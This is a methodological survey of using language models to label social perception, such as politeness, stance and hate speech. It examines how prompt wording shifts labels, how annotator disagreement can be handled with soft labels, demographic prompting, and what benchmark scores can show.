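ChatGPT called 20% of the film reviews neutral when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, and 54% when it did. The researchers' script deleted everything after the word "explanation", which suggests that the label usually came first. If so, the request itself must have changed the labels, not the text of the explanation. A researcher measuring public opinion would have reported quite different shares of neutral opinion depending on which prompt they used.

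These models are from 2023, so the exact effects are probably out of date, but including a definition still has unpredictable results. In the test on the television drama, a definition of mock politeness lowered the accuracy of all three models that received it.

A detailed definition can also make a good score less informative. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) uses a prompt for judging how polite a request would sound to a typical recipient. Among the cues it lists is that "please" softens a request in mid-sentence but can sound like a command at the start, which is the pattern found in the Stanford requests. If a model with this prompt judges "please" as people do, it may just be following the instructions. The prompt also instructs the model not to infer sarcasm unless the wording makes it explicit, so it would be a poor choice for testing mock politeness. Neither point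 is a drawback if the prompt is used as a tool for labeling requests.

The prompt in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) also specifies details that a bare prompt leaves open. It defines stance as an opinion that a statement expresses or implies, and it permits only "favor" or "against". Because the definition includes implied opinions, the model should accept indirect evidence, and with only two options it must choose a side even when there is hardly any evidence. In preliminary tests, asking the model to reason step by step gave similar results, so the researchers kept the faster prompt.

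Even punctuation could once change a model's score considerably. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) altered only separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They used 53 tasks, with one or five solved examples in the prompt, and compared the best and worst of ten random formats for each task. The median difference was 7.5 points of accuracy, and the largest, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was 76. Larger and instruction-tuned models were sensitive too. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, the other won by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. Comparing models on a single prompt could therefore rank them wrongly.

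How each of these changes acts depends partly on how the tester reads the answer.

| Change | Answer read from probabilities | Answer read from written text |
|---|---|---|
| Label word with a high prior | Shifts the answers, but calibration can correct it | Can shift the answers, and the tester can't calibrate |
| Synonyms | Divide the probability of an answer | Cause unusable answers if the script rejects them |
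| Order of options, negated question | Can shift the answers | Can shift the answers |
| Definition | Can shift the answers | Can also make the format harder to follow |
| Demand for an explanation | Acts only as part of the instruction | Also acts through any reasoning before the label |
| Output format | Can change the probabilities of the labels | Also changes how many answers are usable |

### Twenty prompts for the same question

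Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, changed only the phrasing of the prompt, whereas most of the earlier experiments added or removed something. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, and kept the formatting constant. The task was question classification rather than a social judgement, and involved sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for: a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation.

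| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.068 | 0.546 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.578 | 0.097 | 0.392 | 0.756 |

GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer expected. It did worst when asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.02, so chance can't explain a gap of 0.26.

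Accuracy alone doesn't show how many labels change from one prompt to another. Liu therefore also measured pairwise agreement, the share of the $N$ items on which prompts $i$ and $j$ produce the same label:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i(x) = y_j(x)\,\right],$$

where $y_i(x)$ is the label for item $x$ under prompt $i$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs of prompts describes how stable the labels are. It was about 0.71 for GPT-4o mini.

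Two prompts with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ can agree on at most $1 - |a_i - a_j|$ of the items. GPT-4o mini's best and worst prompts must therefore have disagreed on at least 26% of the questions. Prompts with equal accuracy can also disagree a lot. If two prompts are each 80% accurate on a yes-or-no task and make their mistakes on entirely different items, they agree on only 60% of the items. Agreement between prompts needs the same correction for chance as agreement between annotators.

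Liu repeated the experiment with 1,200 statements that the model had to rate on a scale of truthfulness. The scores hardly varied between prompts, and Liu concludes that wording matters less when a task relies on factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the main score gave partial credit for near misses, which makes differences between prompts smaller. When Liu counted only identical ratings, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of the statements. Even the highest of these figures only matched GPT-4o mini's average for question types. Their small spread shows only that most pairs of prompts disagreed about equally often.

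The truthfulness prompts also explained every label, whereas the question prompts only listed them, a difference unrelated to knowledge. When a label such as "entity" is undefined, the rest of the sentence can influence the model's answer more. SocKET's prompts don't define their key words either, so the results for the undefined labels are probably the better guide to how models might respond to them, although "polite" is a much more familiar label than "entity".

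### Whether stronger models are still sensitive

The best recent evidence on a social judgement concerns offensive language and hate speech. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, label the same 3,000 tweets. They kept the definitions and basic instructions constant and varied whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

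Repeating the same design gave very stable labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between different designs, the median fell to 0.76. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was lower still, at 0.54. All seven models followed this order. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. The choice of model mattered most. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%.

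Asking the models to state their confidence didn't solve the problem, since the request itself raised the share of tweets they labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Their stated confidence also matched how often they agreed with themselves across repeated runs and designs better than how often they agreed with people.

In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with every combination of label descriptions, short clarifying notes and solved examples. The models assigned US congressional bills to 21 topics and classified survey answers about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. On the emotion task, GPT-4o's F1 score, weighted by class size, ranged from about 0.75 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. Adding one component to a minimal prompt usually brought most of the gain, and adding more sometimes lowered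 the score.

The clarifying note on the emotion task encouraged the model to approximate a distribution of labels that the researchers considered realistic. Such a hint can improve the model's cut-off without making it any better at recognising emotion, much as calibration does. Gains from the note are therefore weaker evidence of better understanding than gains from a description of what counts as emotional.

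*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared exam-style questions with questions about opinions and values. The effect of a given kind of rewording differed greatly between the two types of question and between the four model families tested. This suggests that a model's stability on exam questions is a poor guide to its stability on social ones. The result applies only indirectly to politeness or stance, because the opinion questions ask for the model's own position, not how people would perceive a text.

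*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a general comparison of how often the newest models answer correctly once and how often they do so consistently. Its 544 questions are in groups of four, each with a question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four questions in a group right on four tries each only 86% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole groups.

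If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would have about a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of giving 16 correct answers in a row. The actual figure was much higher because the errors recurred on the same few questions. So even this model's remaining failures depend on details of the question, and repeating a question would rarely help.

The exam's variants change the item itself, and sometimes its right answer. Most of the errors also involved reading images, so the exam doesn't directly test sensitivity to instructions. The researchers selected questions that some model had already got wrong, so ordinary questions should produce fewer failures.

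Leading models have probably become much less sensitive to separators, spacing and how common a label word is. I expect less improvement where the prompt leaves a choice open, such as how much evidence counts as a stance. A better model still can't work out which threshold the annotators used if it isn't in the prompt. None of these experiments tested reworded politeness or stance questions on a leading model of late 2026, so I can only guess how large the remaining effect is.

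### When a new wording asks a different question

"Is it polite?", "Is it respectful?" and "Is it not rude?" measure different things, despite their similarity. "Send me the file" between colleagues isn't rude, yet few people would call it polite. A joking request to a close friend can be friendly and welcome without being especially respectful. A model that answers these questions differently may be distinguishing them correctly, in which case a tester who counts the differences as instability would penalise correct answers.

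Testing people on the same wordings can help explain why a model's answers change. If people's answers also change, the new wording probably means something different, but if only the model's answers change, the model is reacting to something people ignore. For politeness, a tester could give each wording to a separate group of annotators and compare the shift in their answers with the shift in the model's.

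People's answers also depend on features of a questionnaire that shouldn't matter. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the tweets in their study, collected with five versions of the labelling task. Between versions, the share of tweets that people labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share labelled hate speech 2.7. For models, the figures were 4.6 and 5.1, counting only designs that didn't ask for confidence. The models were therefore more sensitive to the design of the task, though the versions for people and models weren't identical.

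Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Testing a question on people can show that it is ambiguous, but it can't predict which way a model's answers will move.

A changed question is sometimes an improvement. Since SocKET's label "polite" apparently means more polite than average, "Is this more polite than a typical request from a co-worker?" would fit it better than "Is it polite?" does. If accuracy rose with the new question, the likeliest reason would be a better match between question and label, and not a better understanding of politeness. (Telling a model to answer as a member of some group also changes the question, which is a matter of whose judgement the label records.)

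### Choosing, voting and reporting a range

The simplest remedy is to try several prompts and keep the best. Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2024), in *Prompt Selection Matters*, automate the search. However, the best prompt's score may be partly luck. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.72 and a tester compares them on 100 labelled items. Each score has a standard error of about 0.045, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt would appear to have an accuracy of about 0.80. Because all the prompts are tested on the same items, their errors are partly shared, and the real inflation would be smaller but not zero.

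Fang and colleagues therefore divide the work into exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it, and they insist on keeping a set of gold labels out of the prompt design. They also advise researchers to set the required level of agreement in advance, so that they don't keep adjusting the prompt until the score looks good. A test whose prompt was selected with the help of labels is also only loosely "zero-shot". The model sees no solved examples, but the tester has used some to choose the instruction, which may fit the quirks of one dataset better than the construct being measured.

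Testers can avoid choosing a single prompt by running several on each item and keeping the most common label. For GPT-4o mini on question types, Liu found that agreement rose from 0.71 between single prompts to 0.95 between votes of ten prompts. Average accuracy rose by about 9%. The 0.95 may be somewhat too high. If Liu drew the groups of ten at random from the same 20 prompts, two groups would share five prompts on average and so would tend to agree anyway.

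A majority vote across prompts can cancel errors that differ between them. If nine prompts are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But all nine prompts go to the same model, so their errors may overlap. Suppose the model misreads 20% of the items under every wording and gets 87.5% of the rest right under any single one. Each prompt is still 70% accurate (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7), but the vote can reach at most 80%, however many prompts the tester adds, because every prompt gets the same 20% wrong.

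Voting can make the answers to some items less accurate. If only 40% of possible wordings lead to the right answer for a sentence, one random prompt gets it right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of nine random prompts gets it right only about 27% of the time. Liu warns that voting may reinforce a consistent error. The resulting labels would be less valid but look more reliable, because repeated votes would agree more often.

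The shared error may also come from the question the prompts ask. If every prompt asks whether a request is polite in the ordinary sense, but the gold label means "more polite than average", voting across the prompts will not correct the cut-off.

A tester who wants to know how much wording matters should report the spread of scores as well as an average or a vote. Sclar and colleagues recommend giving the range over plausible formats, but the range tends to grow with the number of prompts tried. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between best and worst averages 3.7 standard deviations for 20 prompts and 2.3 for five. With GPT-4o mini's standard deviation of 0.068, those gaps are 0.25 and 0.16. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it is better for comparing experiments with different numbers of prompts.

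The number of model calls, and so the cost, rises in proportion to the number of prompts. Running 20 prompts would take about 5.4 million calls on SocKET's full test set and up to 1.2 million on the reduced version. Sclar and colleagues kept costs down by using most of their calls on the formats that looked best or worst, which let them search 320 formats with GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average. Testers could also give each item one prompt drawn at random from the 20. This takes about as many calls as an ordinary single-prompt test and still estimates the average score over all 20, though it reveals much less about how far the prompts differ.

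## Whose judgement the label records when people disagree

A majority vote does not show how many annotators disagreed, who they were, or whether the same people tend to disagree each time. An average can also hide disagreement. If one email gets four ratings of 3 on a five-point scale and another gets two 1s and two 5s, both average 3, although only the second divided its readers.

Sometimes nobody can recover the lost information. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a well-known dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms that labels those of unknown edibility as poisonous, with no record of which ones they were. HYPO-L also loses information, because Zhang and Wan deleted every sentence on which their two annotators disagreed.

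### Error, information or a choice

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as error, a practice that Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticise in their review of work from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. The practice is reasonable when the question has a definite answer. People misread texts and click the wrong button, and a majority vote corrects most of these mistakes. If five annotators each independently mislabel 10% of clear items, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1%.

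Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement between annotators often reflects something about the text. They asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed. One sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. Some readers inferred that antibiotics treat typhus, but others thought the sentence didn't say so. Nobody disagreed about another sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The amount of disagreement therefore indicated how clearly a sentence expressed the relation.

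They also object to using ever more detailed guidelines to fix low agreement. One set of guidelines required annotators to read a sentence as saying that Monica Lewinsky was in Washington, DC, although it could easily mean that she had left. Such a rule raises agreement by making people record a judgement they may not hold.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. The term avoids the suggestion in "disagreement" that at most one side can be right, since several answers may be reasonable. For example, the reply "I'm just mad at my agent" to the question "Everything ok?" could count as a yes or a no. Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels and points out that even methods designed to learn from variation are mostly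 scored against a single label.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that the right approach depends on what the dataset is for. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views and the dataset keeps the differences. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one written standard, and disagreement is taken as a sign that someone misapplied the standard or that the standard has a gap. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation.

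They tested the difference on 200 tweets, with 20 annotators in each of three groups. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
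| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, so annotators told to apply a standard may still give their personal views unless the instructions explain it in detail. The agreement of 0.78 shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that the rule captures what makes a post hateful.

Both approaches have drawbacks. A descriptive dataset needs many annotators per text to represent a population, and Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected labels from 641 people but for only 15 texts. For a prescriptive dataset, someone has to decide which view to write down and may ignore minorities, but the written standard is visible, so people can challenge it.

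SocKET mixes descriptive and prescriptive labels. The Stanford politeness ratings are descriptive, since people gave their own impressions, but SocKET reduces them to one label per request. Wikipedia's neutrality policy is prescriptive, but the prompt for the bias pairs never mentions it. If the claim is that a model perceives language as people do, it should be tested against descriptive labels, and the model should also match the spread of people's answers.

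### How a model can beat people at agreeing with people

Suppose that 70% of people would call a certain kind of request polite, and that the gold label comes from a vote of three people chosen at random. The vote says "polite" if all three or exactly two of them do:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

A model that always answers "polite" therefore matches the label 78.4% of the time. A randomly chosen person outside the panel says "polite" 70% of the time and "impolite" 30% of the time, and so matches it less often:

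$$0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 0.216 \approx 0.614.$$

The model can lead by 17 points just by knowing which reaction is more common, so it would be misleading to report the lead as superhuman perception of politeness. The person was asked for their own reaction, and the 30% who find the request impolite are not making a mistake. If people were instead asked to guess what most others would say, those who guessed correctly would also score 78.4%. No one can do better on these requests, because the other 21.6% of panels happen to vote the other way.

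A larger panel makes the label more stable but also widens the gap.

| People behind each label | Model that always gives the majority view | Random person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 70.0% |

The model is still ahead by 12 points when the label is a single person's answer, so replacing the vote with one held-out annotator makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the model's advantage. Testers make a different mistake, which favours people, if they compare each annotator with a vote that includes that annotator's own answer. A member of a three-person panel then matches the vote 79% of the time, slightly more often than the model does.

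Högberg and colleagues raise the general puzzle of how labels made by people can be used to train and evaluate a model that is supposed to surpass people. The puzzle is hard to escape for social perception, because there is no reaction beyond people's own for a model to detect more accurately. A model might still predict the majority's reaction better than any one person can, which would be useful.

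### Models and people divide over the same texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with individual people instead of with the result of a vote. They took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The three researchers labelled the texts themselves, without discussing them, and gave the same written instructions to 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle several annotators.

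Agreement among the three people ranged from 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. In the seven tasks where they agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an agreement with them of 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the people averaged 0.28 and the same models 0.29 to 0.44, so these models agreed with the people more than the people agreed with one another. The calculation above predicts the same result for any model that tends to give the more common answer, so this isn't evidence that the models read better.

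The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, models matched a held-out person 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they didn't. Part of this drop is automatic, since a third person's answer is hard to predict when the first two are split. The disagreement among the models is better evidence. If a share $p$ of the models answers "yes", Nakamura and colleagues measure their disagreement as

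$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. It averaged 0.075 on texts where the three people were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split, about what two dissenters among 13 models would produce. Nothing in the method forces the models to disagree about the texts that divide people, so the likely cause is something they share, such as an ambiguous text or an unclear instruction.

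Small changes to the prompt also changed most models' labels more often on these texts. Some of the sensitivity to wording in other experiments may therefore come from borderline items that people would also be unsure about.

### Whose politeness ratings models match

The majority label in a dataset depends on who annotates it. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) studies this with POPQUORN, a dataset whose annotators were recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. For this dataset, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails from 1 to 5, imagining that each came from a colleague. The emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, though other participants had rewritten 2,346 of them to sound more polite. Each email got 6.7 ratings on average, and agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.43. In a separate task, 262 people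 rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were.

Black participants rated the same emails 0.19 points more polite than Asian participants did, and 0.13 points more polite than White participants did. People with a college degree gave ratings 0.15 points lower than people who had only finished high school, and women gave ratings 0.04 points lower than men. The statistical model accounted for differences between emails but not for the habits of individual raters, each of whom rated about 50 emails. A few unusually generous people could therefore shift a small group's average, so the results are less certain than their p-values suggest.

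Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked nine models for the same ratings with no examples in the prompt. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two FLAN models and several open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each email, the researchers measured how far the model's rating was from the average rating in each group of participants. The table shows how much larger this error was for the group in the first column than for the comparison group. A negative number means the model was closer to the group in the first column.

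| Group | Compared with | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 0.07 to 0.27 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| Asian | White | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Women | Men | −0.07 to 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.01 |

All nine models' politeness ratings were significantly closer to those of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Sun and colleagues say the same of offensiveness, but that pattern is less consistent, and one model's ratings were significantly closer to those of Black participants. On politeness, five of the nine models were significantly closer to women's ratings than to men's, though the gap was never more than 0.07 points.

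The racial gaps may come partly from noise in the group averages. Judging by each group's share of the ratings, the White average for an email is based on about 4.9 ratings, but the Black average, where there is one, is based on about 1.4 and the Asian average on about 1.2. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, so even a model that favoured no group would have larger errors when compared with the Black and Asian averages.

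A rough calculation suggests that this effect is large. Suppose that all groups see the emails the same way, and that individual ratings are normally distributed around an email's true average with a standard deviation of 1.1, which fits the published spreads. Suppose also that the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. The model's average error would then be 0.69 for White participants and 0.93 for Black participants. That gap of 0.24 is close to the largest that Sun and colleagues found on politeness.

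Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual ratings, and also accounted for each rater's habits. The models' politeness ratings were still 0.14 to 0.15 points further from Black participants' ratings than from White participants', and the gap on offensiveness was 0.19 to 0.22. They found no significant gap for Asian participants or between men and women. The two studies tested different models, but the simplest interpretation is that noise produced much of the gap for Asian participants in the other study, and that the gap for Black participants is real but small. Overall, demographic categories explained little of the distance between the models' ratings and people's.

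Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the training data may under-represent some groups, but a simpler mechanism would have the same effect. White participants gave nearly three quarters of the ratings, so a model that perfectly predicted the average rating would usually be closest to theirs. If that is the cause, more varied training data would not help.

### Prompts that name a group

Sun and colleagues asked models how polite a Black person, or a woman, would find the email, and found no consistent benefit. With GPT-4, naming the group reduced the politeness error by 0.11 points for Asian participants but increased it by 0.13 for Black participants. With Qwen2.5 7B, it increased the error for both groups.

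One apparent success is doubtful. Naming the group in the prompt reduced GPT-3.5's error on offensiveness by 0.18 points for Black participants, but 71% of its responses to that prompt were invalid, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. Sun and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models decline such questions. The error may have fallen more because of which comments GPT-3.5 rated than because it predicted Black participants' views better.

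Schäfer and colleagues compared prompts that gave a person's gender, race, age, occupation and education with placebo prompts that gave a height, star sign, house number and favourite colour. The demographic details changed GPT-4o's politeness ratings by 0.25 points on average, but the placebo details also changed them substantially, sometimes by more. The researchers conclude that only the demographic details had systematic effects. Even so, a changed rating is weak evidence that the model has taken up someone's perspective, since placebo details can also change it.

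These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, and a current model may follow such prompts better. Even so, people within a group would still differ far more than the groups do. Individual ratings vary by about 1.1 points around an email's average, so knowing that a rater belongs to a group whose ratings average 0.13 points higher hardly helps to predict that person's answer.

### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

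Testers can score a model against the soft label instead of the majority vote. If six of ten people call a request polite, the soft label is 0.6 for "polite" and 0.4 for "impolite". One common score is the cross-entropy between the soft label $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$. A simpler one, the Manhattan distance, adds up the differences:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k, \qquad D(p,q) = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

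Lower is better for both.

| Model's probability of "polite" | Matches the majority | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Accuracy counts the almost certain model as right and the one that gives 0.45 as wrong, although the second is much closer to how people answered. Cross-entropy ranks the two models correctly but is hard to interpret, because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 here and 0 on a request where everyone agrees. It also becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose.

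For ratings on a scale, the size of a miss matters too. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four people rated how sarcastic it was to answer "hi" to Steve's "hi!". On a scale from 1 to 6, their ratings were 1, 1, 2 and 3. The Manhattan distance is 2 whether a system puts all its probability on 4 or on 6, although 4 is the better guess. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability has to move along the scale to match people's ratings, so it is 2.25 for the guess of 4 and 4.25 for the guess of 6.

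A soft label from a few people is only an estimate. If 70% of a population would say "polite" and five people answer, even a model that gives exactly 0.7 will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from their answers. With 15 people, the average distance falls to about 0.19. In their medical task, Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers stabilised at 15 to 20 workers per sentence, several times as many as most datasets have.

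### How well models predict the spread

Leonardelli and colleagues report on the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The systems had to predict the distribution of people's answers, each annotator's answer, or both. The table shows the distances between the predicted and actual distributions. These distances can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Best system | Most frequent distribution | Random |
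|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 3.35 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The best system on irony scored only slightly better than the baseline that always predicts the most common distribution, but it may have been quite close to the lowest achievable distance. The irony texts had about five annotators each, and sampling noise alone would produce a distance of 0.24 on texts where people split 90 to 10 and 0.35 where they split 70 to 30. On the last two tasks, the leading systems used annotators' written explanations of their labels. An explanation can reveal the label, so the large gains on those tasks are weaker evidence of how well systems predict disagreement from the text alone.

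Predicting individuals was harder. On irony, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, against 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label.

In the LeWiDi-2025 competition, the winning team's language model improved a lot when its prompt included earlier labels from the same annotator, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. The second-placed team, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also predicted each annotator's answers from examples, then combined the predictions into a soft label. This fits the weak results of demographic prompts, since a person's earlier ratings show directly whether they are generous or strict. However, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether the systems could predict new people's answers. The systems were also trained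 on the tasks or saw solved examples, so their results are not zero-shot.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) ran a zero-shot test with models that take both text and video. People had answered five questions about 300 TikTok posts related to a 2024 state election in Germany. The researchers ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the share among people. Their main score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two shares, so lower is better. These are the results for the three questions on which people often disagreed.

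| Model | Intolerant | Meant to amuse or provoke | Meant to make people reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models often do worse than medium-sized ones where people disagree. That is true of intolerance in both model families, but the largest Qwen model did best on the other two questions. The result is better evidence that size doesn't guarantee a good match than that size makes the match worse.

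The scores are also poor in absolute terms. A system that ignored the video and always predicted an even split could never score worse than 0.25, because its prediction can't be more than 0.5 from the true share. On the last two questions, most models scored 0.25 or worse. One possible reason, which the researchers also suggest, is that instruction tuning makes models overconfident, so all five runs give the same answer.

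Other recent work reports similar findings. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which is about using such probabilities in statistical analysis, summarises studies of language models as annotators. These studies found that the models partly match human disagreement, and that the match differs between models. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) states its finding in its title.

A poor match doesn't prove that a model can't predict how people would divide, because the prompt usually asks for a single answer, as it did with the Bangla pronouns. A tester could instead ask how many of 100 people would call the request polite. If the model answers "about 60", it can predict that people would disagree, even if its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't reflect this.

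### Separating careless answers and vague questions from real differences

Some disagreement should be discarded, because some annotators click at random and a soft label that includes their answers would reward a model for predicting noise. Aroyo and Welty, who defend disagreement more strongly than most, also remove careless workers. They set aside the least clear sentences, then flag workers who keep disagreeing with the crowd and don't consistently agree with any other worker. They report that such measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. The method protects a minority whose members agree with one another, but it could still flag a sincere person with unusual views.

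Vague instructions are harder to deal with, because even careful people will disagree about them. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for judging whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the instructions rather than from lasting differences between readers.

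In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) break a label into explicit criteria to find the source of disagreement. The task was to sort sentences from commercial documents by the reason they give for buying something: performance, user experience and brand, or obligations and safety. Experts wrote three yes-or-no questions for each category, and several annotators answered all nine for every sentence.

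For each question, the researchers then checked how annotators split on sentences where at least some had said "yes". They excluded the rest because unanimous "no" answers would make a rarely relevant question look reliable. Frequent near-even splits suggest that the question has an unclear boundary. The researchers also counted how often a sentence triggered questions from more than one category. Annotators who must choose a single label for such a sentence may disagree even if they understand it in the same way.

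Most of the instability came from a few of the nine questions, which need clearer wording. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, so several labels should be allowed per sentence. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that neither check can show whether a persistent split on one question comes from vague wording or from a legitimate difference of opinion.

Rewording the question and testing it again helps, but higher agreement doesn't prove that the label is better. A rule that every request containing "please" is polite would produce almost perfect agreement but measure politeness badly. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would also help. If they often change their answers, the disagreement is mostly noise or uncertainty. If they stick to their answers and still differ from one another, they probably perceive the text or apply the word differently.

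For politeness, a tester could ask whether the writer softened the request, whether the writer acknowledged the trouble it causes, and whether the reader would mind receiving it from a colleague. People might agree on the first two questions but disagree on the third, which would then need a soft label. A single majority answer would be enough for the first two.

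## What a score allows one to conclude about social perception

Even when annotators agree completely, a high score shows only that a model gave the same answers they did. Concluding that the model perceives politeness as people do requires several further claims, and the score alone is not evidence for them.

### From matching labels to perceiving politeness

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to language-model benchmarks and distinguish several kinds of evidence. A test has content validity if its items represent all the important aspects of the construct. It has convergent validity if its results agree with other tests of the same or similar things, and discriminant validity if they agree less with tests of different things.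 It has predictive validity if its results predict performance elsewhere.

The table applies these ideas to the Stanford politeness requests in SocKET.

| Claim about a model with a high score | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It would match the labels on similar requests | Enough items, none of them in its training data | About 11,000 requests, but the texts and labels are public |
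| It can judge politeness in general | Items from many kinds of people and settings | Two-sentence requests from two websites |
| It judges politeness and not something related | Agreement with other politeness tests, and less with tests of offensiveness or mood | A strong correlation with offensiveness |
| It judges politeness as people do | The same shifts in judgement when one cue changes | Very little for current models |
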